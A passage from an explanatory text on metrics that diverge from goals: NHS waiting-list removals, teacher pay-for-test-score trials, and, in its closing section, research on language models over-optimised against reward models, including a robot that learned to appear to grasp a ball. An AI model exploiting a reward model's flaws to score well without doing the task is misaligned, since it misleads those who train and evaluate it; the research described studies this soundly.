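Patients have a right to start planned treatment, such as a hip replacement, within 18 weeks of referral. The national standard is that 92% of people on the waiting list should have waited no longer than that. Hospitals have not met this standard since 2016 (Watson and Fisher, 2025, *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down*). NHS England, which runs the National Health Service in England, set an interim target of 65% for March 2026. Ministers also cite the length of the list as evidence of progress.

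The waiting list counts *pathways*, each of which begins with a referral and normally ends when treatment starts. One person can be on several, so the 7.1 million pathways on the list at the end of March 2026 belonged to about 6.0 million people, according to NHS England's *NHS referral to treatment (RTT) waiting times data March 2026* (2026).

A waiting list is a stock that changes only through what flows in and out. If $L_0$ is its length at the start of a month and $L_1$ its length at the end, then

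$$L_1 - L_0 = R - C - U,$$

where $R$ is the number of new referrals, $C$ is the number of pathways that hospitals report as completed, and $U$ is the number of *unreported removals*. Nobody counts $U$ directly. NHS England calculates it as whatever makes the equation balance, so it also absorbs mistakes in the other figures.

In March 2026, hospitals received 1,953,170 referrals. They completed 323,687 pathways by admitting the patient for treatment and 1,387,720 in other ways, a total of 1,711,407. Referrals therefore exceeded reported completions by 241,763, and without unreported removals the list would have grown by that number. Instead it fell from 7.22 million to 7.10 million, as Simons (2026), in *NHS wait list down to 7.1 million as interim 18-week target met*, reports. Putting these numbers into the equation gives

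$$-120{,}000 \approx 241{,}763 - U, \qquad U \approx 362{,}000.$$

(The list totals are rounded, so the answer could be about 10,000 higher or lower.)

Completed pathways, $C$, include treatments, but also cases in which a doctor decides to monitor the condition or not to treat the patient, the patient declines treatment, or the patient dies. Unreported removals, $U$, can include patients whom hospitals dropped, but also patients who were treated in an earlier month and whose hospitals recorded it too late. Hospitals must submit each month's completions by the 13th working day of the next month. If they discover a completion after that, they take it off the list but don't add it to the later month's count, although they can revise their old figures twice a year.

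### Whether more treatment shortened the list

The waiting list reached a record 7.77 million in September 2023 and then began to shrink. The health secretary, Wes Streeting, credited the government's interventions and the work of NHS staff. Watson and Fisher examined this claim for QualityWatch, a research programme that monitors the quality of care, and concluded that the care hospitals reported was "not enough to explain the reduction". In May 2025, hospitals reported 86 completed pathways for every 100 new ones. Unreported removals from the list averaged 244,578 a month over the two years to March 2025, while the whole list fell by 29,814 between April and May 2025.

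This accounting is correct, but it doesn't establish why the list stopped growing. Referrals also exceeded reported completions, and hospitals also made unreported removals, while the list was getting longer. The explanation depends on which flows changed. Watson and Fisher found that the gap between referrals and completions narrowed slightly and that unreported removals increased from September 2023.

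According to Sky News figures in Vibe 107.6's *Nearly one fifth of improvement to hospital waiting list under Labour*, the list fell by 330,000 in the 18 months after Labour took office in July 2024, whereas it had risen by more than 400,000 in the previous government's last 18 months. Unreported removals increased from 4.3 million to 4.6 million between the two periods. By simple subtraction, the additional 300,000 removals account for about two-fifths of the 730,000 difference. Sky News attributes nearly a fifth to them, so it must have used a different baseline. On either calculation, the additional removals explain a substantial part of the improvement but probably not most of it. The rest came from a better balance between referrals and reported completions, which does not necessarily mean more treatment.

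The case is stronger for March 2026, when the interim target fell due. That month had roughly 362,000 unreported removals, about 117,000 more than the earlier two-year average. The waiting list fell by about 120,000, so with an average number of removals it would hardly have fallen. *Elective target hit after spike in ‘unreported removals’*, in HSJ, a journal for health managers, quotes experts who attributed the "majority of the improvement" that month to a record number of such removals.

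Removals can also help a hospital meet the 18-week target. Of every 1,000 pathways on the list in February 2026, 626 had lasted no more than 18 weeks. If staff deleted 40 of the longer ones, the share would rise from 62.6% to 65.2% without anyone receiving treatment. The actual figure for March was 65.3%. Patients also joined the list and started treatment during the month, so this doesn't mean that deletions produced the rise, but the comparison illustrates how few deletions could determine whether a hospital meets the target.

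### Paying hospitals to check their lists

Some entries should come off the waiting list because the patient has moved abroad, paid for private treatment, recovered, or been listed twice by mistake. Checking for such cases is called *validation*, and NHS England ran a "validation sprint" from April to June 2025.

NHS England also paid for the work, according to ministers' answers to Parliament. Stuart Andrew (2026), the opposition Conservatives' health spokesman, summarised those answers in a letter to the statistics regulator. His complaint that ministers have avoided questions about the list is a party's claim. The answers show that NHS England paid £33 for each clock stop (an event that ends a patient's recorded wait) above an agreed baseline, and spent £32.5 million on validation in 2025/26. During the sprint, there were around 250,000 more removals than in the same weeks of the previous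 year. The health department had not estimated whether the sprint was good value, and it doesn't hold a central count of the pathways that validation removed.

At £33 each, £32.5 million would pay for about 986,000 additional clock stops. That is about three times the fall of 312,463 in the waiting list over the same year. The comparison is rough, because some of these pathways would have closed soon anyway and some of the money may have been paid at a different rate.

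The payment gives a hospital a reason to end a patient's wait whether or not the patient still needs care. Before the scheme began, HSJ reported warnings that it could be "wide open to gaming". Under official guidance meant to prevent this, a clinician must agree before a hospital returns a patient to the referring doctor, and the patient and their GP should receive a letter. Ministers have not published figures on how often hospitals follow these rules or how many patients they remove wrongly.

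An evaluator also cannot measure validation by counting unreported removals. If staff find an outdated entry and record the closure in time, it appears among the month's completed pathways, but if they find that the pathway ended months ago, it becomes an unreported removal. Getting hospitals to record closures promptly would therefore raise reported completions and lower unreported removals, even if hospitals treated the same patients.

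Some patients may leave the list without anyone deciding to remove them. Watson and Fisher describe referrals that wait in an electronic system because no appointment is available. The system removes them from its list after 180 days without action, and it is unclear how many of these referrals ever appear in the national figures. HSSIB, which investigates patient safety in England, examines the risk to patients who "drop off" lists in the same system in *Electronic referrals for ongoing care* (2026).

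### NHS England's defence

NHS England rejects the suggestion that removals explain the shorter list. In Paul's LBC news report, *NHS 'removing patients from waiting lists'*, a spokesperson calls the claim "completely misleading" and attributes the fall to record numbers of appointments, tests and scans. In NHS England's *Derived unreported removals*, statisticians add that unreported removals have existed for as long as anyone has been able to calculate them, and that they averaged 17% of all removals before the pandemic and have averaged 14% since 2021.

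The five-year average is good evidence that the current government did not invent the practice. It is weaker evidence about why the list fell, because it can hide large changes from month to month, and a few of those months mattered a great deal. People also disagree about individual months. The Independent's *NHS waiting list falls to lowest level in almost three years* reports that removals for reasons other than extra appointments rose from about 264,000 in October 2025 to about 346,300 in November. But Gooroo's *18-weeks recovery stalls as admissions fall*, on the blog of a firm that makes waiting-list software, finds nothing particularly unusual about November's total.

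NHS England also argues that unreported removals are similar in kind to reported completions. It used its more detailed weekly records to look for pathways that vanish from the list, and matched these with records of hospital visits. The results for 2025 were as follows.

| | Reported completions | Unreported removals |
|---|---|---|
| Patient started treatment | 50% | 49% |
| Decision not to treat | 29% | 23% |
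| Patient missed the first appointment | 1% | 11% |
| Some outpatient or inpatient activity before or after removal | At least 87% | At least 73% |
| Some activity after the wait ended | 36% | 32% |

For unreported removals, the first three rows cover only the 113,000 cases with a valid reason on record, so they are less reassuring than they look. The health minister Karin Smyth (2026) told Parliament in a written answer that there were 3.18 million unreported removals in 2025/26, which means the reasons are known for fewer than 4% of them. Hospitals that record a reason may also differ from those that don't.

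The last two rows have much better coverage. They show that most unreported removals had some recorded hospital activity, but up to 27% had none, compared with up to 13% of reported completions. Applied to the year's total, 27% would be about 860,000 pathways. The true number is probably lower, because the matching leaves out scans and visits that nobody could link to a pathway. The 860,000 also includes people who never turned up for their first appointment, whom hospitals may legitimately remove. But some patients with recorded activity may still have needed an operation when their pathway disappeared, because a hospital visit doesn't always include treatment.

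The table also shows that only half of reported completions happened because treatment started, which weakens the government's use of them as evidence of treatment. In the year to March 2026, completions per working day rose by 3.2%, slightly more than the 3.0% rise in referrals. But completions in which the hospital admitted the patient for treatment fell by 0.8%. All of the growth came from completions without an admission, which include both outpatient treatment and decisions not to treat.

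### The list after March 2026

The improvement in March did not last. By September 2026 the list had grown to 7.38 million, its highest level since the previous October, according to COVER's *NHS wait list sees third consecutive monthly increase* (2026). Such a rise is to be expected after an unusual number of removals, because staff can delete an outdated entry only once. A burst of checking shortens the list but does not change how many people join it each month. In the year to June, referrals per working day rose by 3.3% and completions by 2.8%, according to NHS England's *NHS referral to treatment (RTT) waiting times data June 2026* (2026).

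LBC's *NHS waiting list hits 7.37million despite record treatment levels* reports that the waiting list grew during a summer in which hospitals delivered a record 4.7 million planned treatments, procedures and appointments. The list can grow even when more people are getting care, if referrals rise faster than treatments. Its length can therefore make hospitals look worse than they are, as well as better.

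The *Review of compliance with the Code of Practice for Statistics* (2026), published in March by the Office for Statistics Regulation, an independent body that sets standards for official figures, concluded that the waiting-list statistics still met the required standards. It also asked NHS England to explain unreported removals, investigate why pathways close and set out how it would reduce the number. NHS England then published its explanation and began including unreported removals in its national figures. Replying to Andrew's letter of June 2026, the Office for Statistics Regulation (2026) welcomed these steps but agreed with part of his complaint. The statistics still don't clearly separate treated patients from those whom hospitals removed without treatment, or show how many of the removed patients later rejoin the list. The number who rejoin matters because a new referral starts a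 new clock, which would hide the time a wrongly removed patient had already waited.

On its page about planned improvements, *Referral to Treatment (RTT) Waiting Times Statistics*, NHS England promised a nine-week effort to improve hospitals' data in summer and autumn 2026 and a "deep dive" into the reasons for unreported removals. It does not appear to have published the results by mid-November. Until it does, the evidence supports only the claim that unreported removals helped to shorten the list, especially in March 2026, which is much narrower than what either side claims. Nobody outside the hospitals can tell how many of the people removed still needed treatment.

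## Paying teachers for test scores

Schools have been easier to study than England's emergency departments, where researchers had no comparison group. In several countries, researchers have chosen by lottery which schools would pay teachers for test scores, and pupils can sit a second test that carries no reward. Researchers can therefore check whether Campbell was right to worry about teaching to the test.

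### A trial in Pakistan

The clearest comparison comes from a chain of private schools in Pakistan whose pupils are mostly from well-off families. Brown and Andrabi (2022), in *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Employee Productivity*, randomly assigned 234 schools to different ways of setting teachers' raises for 2018. In one group, every teacher got a 5% raise. In the rest, raises ranged from 0 to 10%, depending on how a teacher ranked against colleagues at the same school. The top tenth got 10%, and those around the middle got 5%.

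Some of these schools used what Brown and Andrabi call *objective* pay, which ranked teachers by their pupils' test scores. The ranking compared each pupil with all the pupils in the chain who had started at the same level, so a teacher gained nothing from having a strong class. The other schools used *subjective* pay, in which a manager, usually the principal or vice-principal, rated each teacher. The manager had to name between four and ten criteria in advance, such as handling bad behaviour better, improving pupils' spoken English or helping with an after-school event. Both schemes offered the same raises to the same shares of teachers and cost the chain the same amount.

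The table compares each scheme with the flat raise. Effects on pupils are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely pupils differ. A gain of 0.09 SD would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The last column gives the probability that chance alone would produce at least as large a gap between the two schemes if they had the same effect.

| Outcome | Objective pay | Subjective pay | Probability of such a gap by chance |
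|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores | +0.092 SD | +0.086 SD | 0.89 |
| Pupil survey, all outcomes | −0.033 SD | +0.017 SD | 0.09 |
| Pupils' love of learning | −0.088 SD | 0.000 SD | 0.08 |
| Pupils wanting to change school | +0.086 SD | −0.032 SD | Below 0.01 |
| Quality of teaching on video (7-point scale) | −0.07 points | 0.00 points | 0.10 |
| Test preparation per 20 minutes of class | +0.58 minutes | +0.11 minutes | 0.02 |
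| Days the teacher was present | +2.4 | +5.9 | 0.30 |

Judged by test scores alone, the two schemes did equally well. The final test counted towards raises under objective pay, so drilling could have inflated scores under that scheme. But the test also included questions from the previous year's syllabus and from international exams, neither of which appeared in the chain's own standard exams. Pupils under objective pay gained 0.19 SD on the previous year's material and 0.12 SD on the international questions, more than they gained on the test as a whole. They had evidently learned more than the answers to familiar questions, although good exam technique would help on any test.

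In the survey, pupils reported how much they enjoyed learning, how they felt about cheating and about other people's troubles, how curious they were, and whether they would like to change schools. The schemes differed on love of learning and on wanting to change schools, but the survey shows no clear difference in ethics, curiosity or interest in public affairs.

This is better evidence for choosing between the two schemes than for calling objective pay harmful. *The Effects of Performance Pay among Private School Teachers in Pakistan*, a summary from J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of social policy, concludes that objective pay "negatively affected" pupils' socio-emotional development. But the fall in the overall survey result was not statistically significant compared with the flat raise. The published figures imply a confidence interval from about −0.10 to +0.03 SD, which includes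 a noticeable harm and a small benefit.

If the estimates are taken at face value, subjective pay, which is based on the manager's rating, is a better choice than objective pay for a school that places any positive value on a love of learning, because test scores are level under the two schemes. The choice between objective pay and a flat raise depends on how much the school values a love of learning. Objective pay raised scores by 0.092 SD and lowered the survey result by 0.033 SD compared with a flat raise, so it is better unless the school values an SD on the survey at more than about 2.8 times an SD on the test.

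### What teachers did differently

Brown and Andrabi also recorded 6,800 hours of lessons and had trained reviewers score them. Under objective pay, the classroom atmosphere was somewhat worse, with more shouting and harsher discipline, and teachers involved pupils less. Test preparation rose about fivefold, from roughly 8 seconds in every 20 minutes to roughly 43 seconds, but that is still under 4% of class time. If objective pay made school less enjoyable, the change in how teachers ran ordinary lessons is probably a bigger reason than the extra test preparation.

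Teachers may behave better when they know they're being filmed, especially if their manager decides their raise. Brown and Andrabi therefore promised that managers wouldn't see the videos, arrived unannounced within a two-month window, and filmed each teacher for several hours. Teachers reacted to the camera mostly in the first hour, and leaving that hour out made little difference to the results.

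Some of the changes were improvements. Teachers under both schemes did more to adapt lessons to pupils of different abilities. Teachers usually came to work 145 days, and those under subjective pay came about six days more than those with a flat raise, although that estimate is imprecise. When Brown and Andrabi left out teachers who had taken long leave or worked only one term, the increase was about three days and clearly significant.

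### Replacing the metric with a manager's judgement

Rewarding teachers directly for test scores raised scores no more than letting managers choose what to reward. One reason is that the managers cared about scores too. When asked to rate invented teachers, they gave pupils' test-score growth about twice as much weight as either attendance or classroom discipline.

Brown and Andrabi's other explanation is that teachers saw test scores as largely outside their control. A pupil may do badly because of trouble at home, however well the teacher worked. Teachers under subjective pay were more likely to agree that those who worked harder earned more. In their calculation, this stronger link between effort and pay raised scores under subjective pay by about 0.024 SD relative to objective pay, while the weaker focus on tests lowered them by about 0.03 SD, so the two effects nearly cancel. The calculation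 fits the test results almost perfectly, but its inputs are too uncertain for the fit to mean much. It also leaves about half of the difference in the survey unexplained.

Comparing managers gives more direct evidence of a trade-off. Managers wrote goals for each teacher every year, and they had written that year's goals before anyone knew which pay scheme a school would get. In most of the schools with subjective pay, those goals then determined raises. When the goals put more weight on test scores, tying pay to the goals led to higher scores and worse survey results. So subjective pay could produce the same problem as objective pay when a manager used it to reward test scores.

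A manager's rating is still a number that determines pay, and it can be inaccurate or biased. Teachers judged how accurately their manager rated three colleagues. Subjective pay had no effect on test scores under the fifth of managers they judged least accurate. In related work, Brown and Andrabi found that managers rated men 10% higher than women with similar teaching and results when the rating affected raises, but not when it served only as feedback. More frequent classroom observation greatly reduced this bias.

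When Brown and Andrabi asked teachers about discrimination, those under subjective pay were no more likely to report it than those under objective pay. An evaluator who relied on that question would have missed the bias. The managers in this chain watched each teacher's lessons nearly five times a year, about twice as often as American principals do, so the results may not hold in schools where managers rarely enter a classroom.

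### Two earlier trials, in Kenya and India

The researchers in Pakistan measured how pupils felt about school. Two earlier trials instead tracked scores on tests that carried no reward and reached opposite conclusions.

Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), in *Teacher Incentives*, studied rural Kenyan primary schools, half of which could win prizes for their teachers if pupils did well in the district exams. The prize formula gave a low mark to any pupil who didn't sit the exam. Without that rule, a school could have raised its average by keeping weak pupils at home. In the schools that could win prizes, a larger share of enrolled pupils sat the exam, but the dropout rate didn't change.

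Scores rose on the district exams that counted towards the prizes, but not on a separate exam. Teachers were absent about a fifth of the time, and the prizes did not improve their attendance. They set no more homework and taught in much the same way, but they held more exam-preparation sessions. The gains on the rewarded exams disappeared after the prizes ended. Someone who looked only at the district exams would have recommended the scheme to other schools, but the other measurements suggest that the prizes paid for exam practice.

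*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports a similar trial in government primary schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, where teachers earned bonuses if their pupils improved in mathematics and language. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 SD higher in mathematics and 0.17 SD higher in language than pupils in comparison schools. They gained on unfamiliar questions that tested understanding as well as on routine ones. They also scored 0.11 SD higher in science and 0.18 SD higher in social studies, and these gains in subjects that carried no bonus strengthened the case for the policy.

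Teachers' attendance didn't improve in India either, so it can't explain the contrast. Their work while at school probably matters more. Teachers in the bonus schools reported setting more homework, giving practice tests and holding extra classes outside normal hours. Extra classes add teaching time instead of taking it from other subjects, and a child who reads better can learn more from a science textbook. In the multitask model's terms, effort on one task may have improved results on others.

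The tests also differed. In Andhra Pradesh, the rewarded tests deliberately included questions that pupils couldn't answer by memorising the textbook, so coaching for them was closer to teaching the subject. The Kenyan prizes depended on the existing district exams, which teachers knew well. The Indian bonus also rose with every further gain, whereas a Kenyan school had to rank among the winners to get anything. Any of these differences could explain the contrast, and two trials in different countries aren't enough to tell which one did.

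Neither trial had a survey like the Pakistani one, so the finding of no harm in India applies only to the outcomes that Muralidharan and Sundararaman measured. Children there may or may not have enjoyed school less.

### Score inflation

Education researchers call it *score inflation* when pupils' test scores rise by more than their knowledge of the subject. This can happen because a test covers only part of a subject, and often much the same part every year.

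Suppose a mathematics course teaches 100 skills, and the yearly test always draws on the same 20. Pupils at first know half of the tested skills and half of the untested ones, so they know 50 skills and score 50%. Their teacher then concentrates on the tested skills, which leaves her less time for the others. Pupils now know 18 of the 20 tested skills and 36 of the other 80. Their score has risen 40 points to 90%, but they know only 4 more skills than before. They would gain 4 points on a second test drawn evenly from all 100 skills, so the other 36 points are inflation. Pupils still know slightly more than they did, so an inflated score doesn't always mean that teaching got worse.

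From 1996–97, Chicago's public schools held back pupils in certain grades who scored too low on a standardized test, and put schools with many low scorers on probation. The policy gave teachers and principals strong reasons to raise scores, though it didn't pay them to do so. Brian Jacob (2005) found in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* that mathematics and reading scores rose sharply relative to both their earlier trend and scores in other large Midwestern cities. But the policy didn't improve younger pupils' scores on Illinois's own test, which had much lower stakes for the schools.

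Jacob traced the gains to skills specific to the rewarded test and to pupils trying harder on it. He also found that teachers moved more pupils into special education, held some back before they reached a grade where the test counted, and shifted effort away from science and social studies. So the Chicago scores could have misled an evaluator because of which pupils and subjects they covered, as well as because they were inflated.

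*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (2000), by researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, compared the Texas state test that determined schools' ratings with the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test given to a sample of pupils with no consequences for their schools. Gains on the state test were several times as large as those on the national one. The gap between white pupils and pupils of colour shrank substantially on the state test but grew slightly on the national test.

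Inflation can't explain all of the excess. A state test should follow what the state teaches, so Texan pupils may have learned material that the national test didn't cover. Pupils also have less reason to concentrate on a test that has no consequences for them or their school. Texas made some real progress, since its fourth-graders gained more in mathematics on the national test than fourth-graders nationwide. But someone who took the state results at face value would have greatly overestimated the improvement and concluded that inequality was falling quickly.

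### Teachers who stay after the incentive ends

An incentive can also affect who teaches, though this takes longer to show up in results. In Pakistan, teachers whose pupils made above-average progress tended to move to schools that offered performance pay. According to J-PAL, after one year average teacher quality, measured by pupils' progress, had fallen by 0.019 SD in schools with flat raises and risen by 0.003 SD in schools with performance pay. The 0.022 SD gap is about a quarter of the direct effect on scores. But much of the gap came from teachers moving between schools in the same chain, so the chain would gain less by introducing performance pay everywhere.

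Before the 2009–10 school year, New York City gave nearly every teacher tenure, a strong form of job protection, after three years. In November 2009, the mayor announced that pupils' test results would count in the decision. The share of newly eligible teachers who received tenure fell from 97% in 2010 to 64% in 2012. *Performance Screens for School Improvement* (Loeb, Miller and Wyckoff, 2015) reports that the city typically extended the probation of teachers who did not receive tenure instead of dismissing them.

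The new metric was a teacher's *value-added*, which is how much better her pupils do on a test than their earlier results and backgrounds would predict. In *Screening with Multitasking*, Dinerstein and Opper (2022) compared teachers on probation with tenured teachers, who had nothing to gain. They followed the same teachers before and after the announcement because a recession and a hiring freeze had changed who was entering the profession.

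Teachers on probation raised their value-added on the tests that counted towards tenure by 0.015 to 0.033 SD, depending on the method. Over the same period, they did worse on an index of unrewarded outcomes made up of pupils' attendance, course grades and later test scores. The clearest falls were in the following year's test scores and grades, which suggests that teachers put short-term results ahead of lasting knowledge. Once teachers had tenure, their value-added returned to what it would have been without the incentive.

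But Dinerstein and Opper also found that the teachers who were best at the unrewarded work raised their test results the most when their jobs depended on those results. To see why this helps, suppose every teacher must spend one hour a day on test material and one on everything else, and can choose how to use a third hour. An hour of Ann's time produces 4 units of test results or 5 of other learning. An hour of Ben's time produces 3 units of test results or 1 of other learning.

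If neither teacher knows that the school will judge them on tests, each uses the free hour for what they do best. Ann produces 4 units of test results and 10 of other learning, while Ben produces 6 and 1. If the school then keeps the teacher with the better test results, it keeps Ben. If the school announces the rule in advance, Ann switches her free hour to test results and produces 8 and 5. Ben already uses his for test results, so he stays at 6 and 1, and the school keeps Ann. Her total output falls from 14 to 13 during probation but returns to 14 once she has tenure, twice Ben's 7.

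To find out whether such gains exceed the losses, Dinerstein and Opper needed to add test scores, attendance and grades together. They used high-school graduation as a common measure. For each outcome $k$, they estimated how well a teacher's value-added, $\mu_k$, predicts whether her pupils later graduate, and used the result as a weight, $\omega_k$. With the rewarded test scores as outcome 1, a teacher's total is

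$$\text{total} = \mu_1 + \frac{1}{\omega_1}\sum_{k\geq 2}\omega_k\,\mu_k.$$

Dividing by $\omega_1$ puts everything into units of test scores. If an extra unit of attendance predicted graduation twice as strongly as an extra unit of test scores, it would count as two units of test scores.

Dinerstein and Opper then simulated a rule that gives tenure to the top 67% of teachers by test-score value-added, with and without teachers' response to its announcement. The response changed the tenure decision for only 4.3% of teachers, but those who gained tenure because of it were far better at the unrewarded work than those who lost it. The table shows the average change per teacher. Its figure for the unrewarded loss during probation is implied by their break-even time of 3.5 years.

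| Effect of announcing the rule, per year | Rewarded test scores | Unrewarded outcomes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| During three years of probation | +0.015 | −0.065 | −0.050 |
| After tenure | −0.001 | +0.056 | +0.055 |

Losses over three years of probation total about 0.15, which a tenured teacher makes up in a little under three years. This estimate is somewhat generous, because every new teacher contributes to the losses but only two-thirds of them get tenure. Counting all new teachers' losses against the gains from those who stay raises the break-even time to about four years. An evaluation that ended with probation would therefore count only the losses, even if it tracked every outcome in the index.

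These figures compare a rule that teachers know about with the same rule applied by surprise. They don't show whether New York was right to use test scores for tenure. The later gains are also a forecast that assumes tenured teachers keep performing as they did without the incentive. In a revised version of the paper, Dinerstein and Opper (2023) show that the effect on selection depends on whether more effort on one task makes effort on the other harder or easier. The same unknown determines whether a bonus harms unrewarded work in the clinic model.

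Dinerstein and Opper present their result as an exception to Campbell's law, since test scores became a better guide to which teachers to keep once the scores had consequences. The exception covers only that use, because during probation the scores were a worse guide to what pupils were learning, as Campbell expected.

### Doubts about the unrewarded outcomes

A survey of children's feelings is much less reliable than a mathematics test, but random error doesn't favour either scheme. It makes effects look smaller when researchers express them in standard deviations, because the error adds to the spread. If half of the variation in pupils' answers were noise, a true difference of 0.07 SD between the schemes would appear as about 0.05 SD. Noise is more likely to hide a real harm than to produce a false one, so a survey that finds no significant difference is weak evidence that a scheme is safe.

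Errors that depend on the incentive are more serious. A pupil whose teacher has become stricter may call herself easily distracted because she is comparing herself with a higher standard. This is one reason to prefer the question about wanting to change schools, which doesn't require pupils to assess themselves. The result for that question was also the clearest in the Pakistani survey and remained statistically significant after a strict correction for testing five outcomes.

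Readers may also suspect that researchers measured many outcomes and emphasised whichever looked bad. The usual protection is to register the outcomes before seeing any data. Andrabi and Brown registered the trial in *Subjective versus Objective Performance Pay for Teachers* (2019) only after the pay schemes had ended and they had seen mid-year grades and classroom videos. They listed test scores, attendance and the quality of teaching as primary outcomes, and pupils' socio-emotional skills as secondary. The registry entry describes raises of up to 15% and 155 schools, which differs from the published design.

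The registration therefore offers little protection for the findings from the videos and somewhat more for the survey. Pupils had been due to fill in the survey two months before the registration, so the researchers could no longer choose new questions. The four main areas came from the school chain, which displayed them on its walls as priorities for its teachers. The researchers could still have chosen how to combine the answers and which results to stress.

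Dinerstein and Opper had less freedom to choose weights, because graduation determined them. But some course grades received negative weights, as if raising them made a pupil less likely to graduate. The two researchers got similar results when all the weights were positive. An evaluator who distrusts both surveys and weights can look at the following year's test scores alone, which fell in New York. Those scores are as objective as the rewarded metric and an obvious outcome to choose in advance.

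## Language models trained against a reward model

The school trials compared a few pay schemes at a time. Nobody could raise the pressure on a teacher in a hundred small steps and test her pupils after each one. Researchers can do the equivalent with a language model, so they can find roughly where the rewarded metric and progress toward the goal stop rising together. To make this practical, they usually use a second program's scores instead of measuring the goal directly.

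### How people's choices become a reward

Developers start with a model that can already answer questions, have it write several answers to each of many prompts, and collect people's choices between pairs of them. The reward model learns to give every answer a score, so that the gap between two scores predicts the choice. In the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that someone prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

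$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}},$$

where $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the two scores. Answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that is one point ahead wins 73% of the time.

The reward model can now score answers that nobody has read. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes $n$ answers and the user sees only the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the language model, whereas reinforcement learning trains it to write answers that score higher. Either way, users will see more of any kind of answer that the reward model overrates.

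To measure how far a model has moved from its starting point, researchers use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = E_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the tuned model gives answer $y$, $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability, and the average is over the tuned model's answers. The divergence is zero if the probabilities haven't changed. If a model starts out giving a short answer half the time and a long one half the time, and training makes it give the long one 90% of the time, the divergence is $0.9\log 1.8 + 0.1\log 0.2$, or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. For best-of-n sampling, the standard formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$ gives 0.19 for the best of two answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

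### A large model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI studied how the score and the quality of answers diverge as optimisation continues. Collecting enough human judgements at every stage would have cost too much, so they treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the truth and called its output the *gold* score. They used this model to label pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimised a language model against one of these proxies and recorded both scores along the way. They did not optimise against the gold score, so it served as an audit measure.

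The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and his co-authors found that these formulas fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The number $\alpha$ describes how much optimisation raises the gold score at first, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the gains run out. Both depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods.

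With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the best-of-n formula gives the gold scores in the table. The proxy column assumes for simplicity that the proxy score equals $d$. (In the experiments, it eventually rose roughly in proportion to $d$.)

| Distance $d$ | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

The gold score peaks at 2.5 when $d = 5$, and by $d = 10$ the answers are no better than the starting model's. Someone judging by the proxy would think the answers at $d = 8$ had improved four times as much as those at $d = 2$, but the gold score is the same at both.

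The reinforcement-learning curve falls more gently. It peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, whereas the best-of-n curve returns to zero at twice its peak distance. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, for example, the reinforcement-learning score peaks at 1.8 at a distance of 4.5 and returns to zero at 12.2.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then tested it on up to 60,000. That is a better test than fitting a curve to data they already had. But 60,000 answers only reach a distance of about 3.2. To reach $d = 5$, a model would have to write about 200 billion answers to each prompt, so the lower half of the table illustrates the formula with values that no one has observed using this method.

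The gold score declined less with larger reward models, which had smaller values of $\beta$. Training the reward models on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Developers often subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the reward to keep a model near its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early and didn't produce better answers at any given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

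Two of the Goodhart mechanisms described earlier help explain the shape of the curve. The regressional effect can account for a low $\alpha$, but with independent, normally distributed noise it would never make the gold score fall. Gao and his co-authors attribute most of the fall to the extremal effect, because an optimised model writes answers unlike those the reward model learned from. They didn't expect adversarial effects, since their models weren't capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model.

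Similar curves appear with some newer methods that train the language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested such methods, using another language model, GPT-4, to judge how often the answers beat reference answers. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates well, but a simple quadratic in $d$ had a similar error, so the data don't establish that the curve is logarithmic. Correcting for answer length, which a model can easily exploit, did not stop over-optimisation, and Rafailov and colleagues think it may have made it worse.

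The main weakness of the 2022 experiment is that the gold score comes from a model. The curves show how a small reward model's scores diverge from a large one's, but they don't measure any gap between the labels and what people want. People sometimes choose an answer that only looks right. Gao and his co-authors mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without doing so. A gold model trained on such choices would also score them highly. Reward models may also share mistakes that people don't make. If so, comparing two of them would understate the problem.

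### What more comparisons can buy

Gao and his co-authors found no clear formula for the effect of adding comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then found the $n$ at which best-of-n sampling gave each proxy's highest average gold score. That peak score increased roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons.

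$\sqrt{\log M}$ grows very slowly, from 2.5 for 600 comparisons to 3.6 for 300,000. Reaching twice its value at 600 comparisons would take about 130 billion.

Aouad and his co-authors derive the rate from a simplified model in which the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that the average gain over the starting model can't exceed

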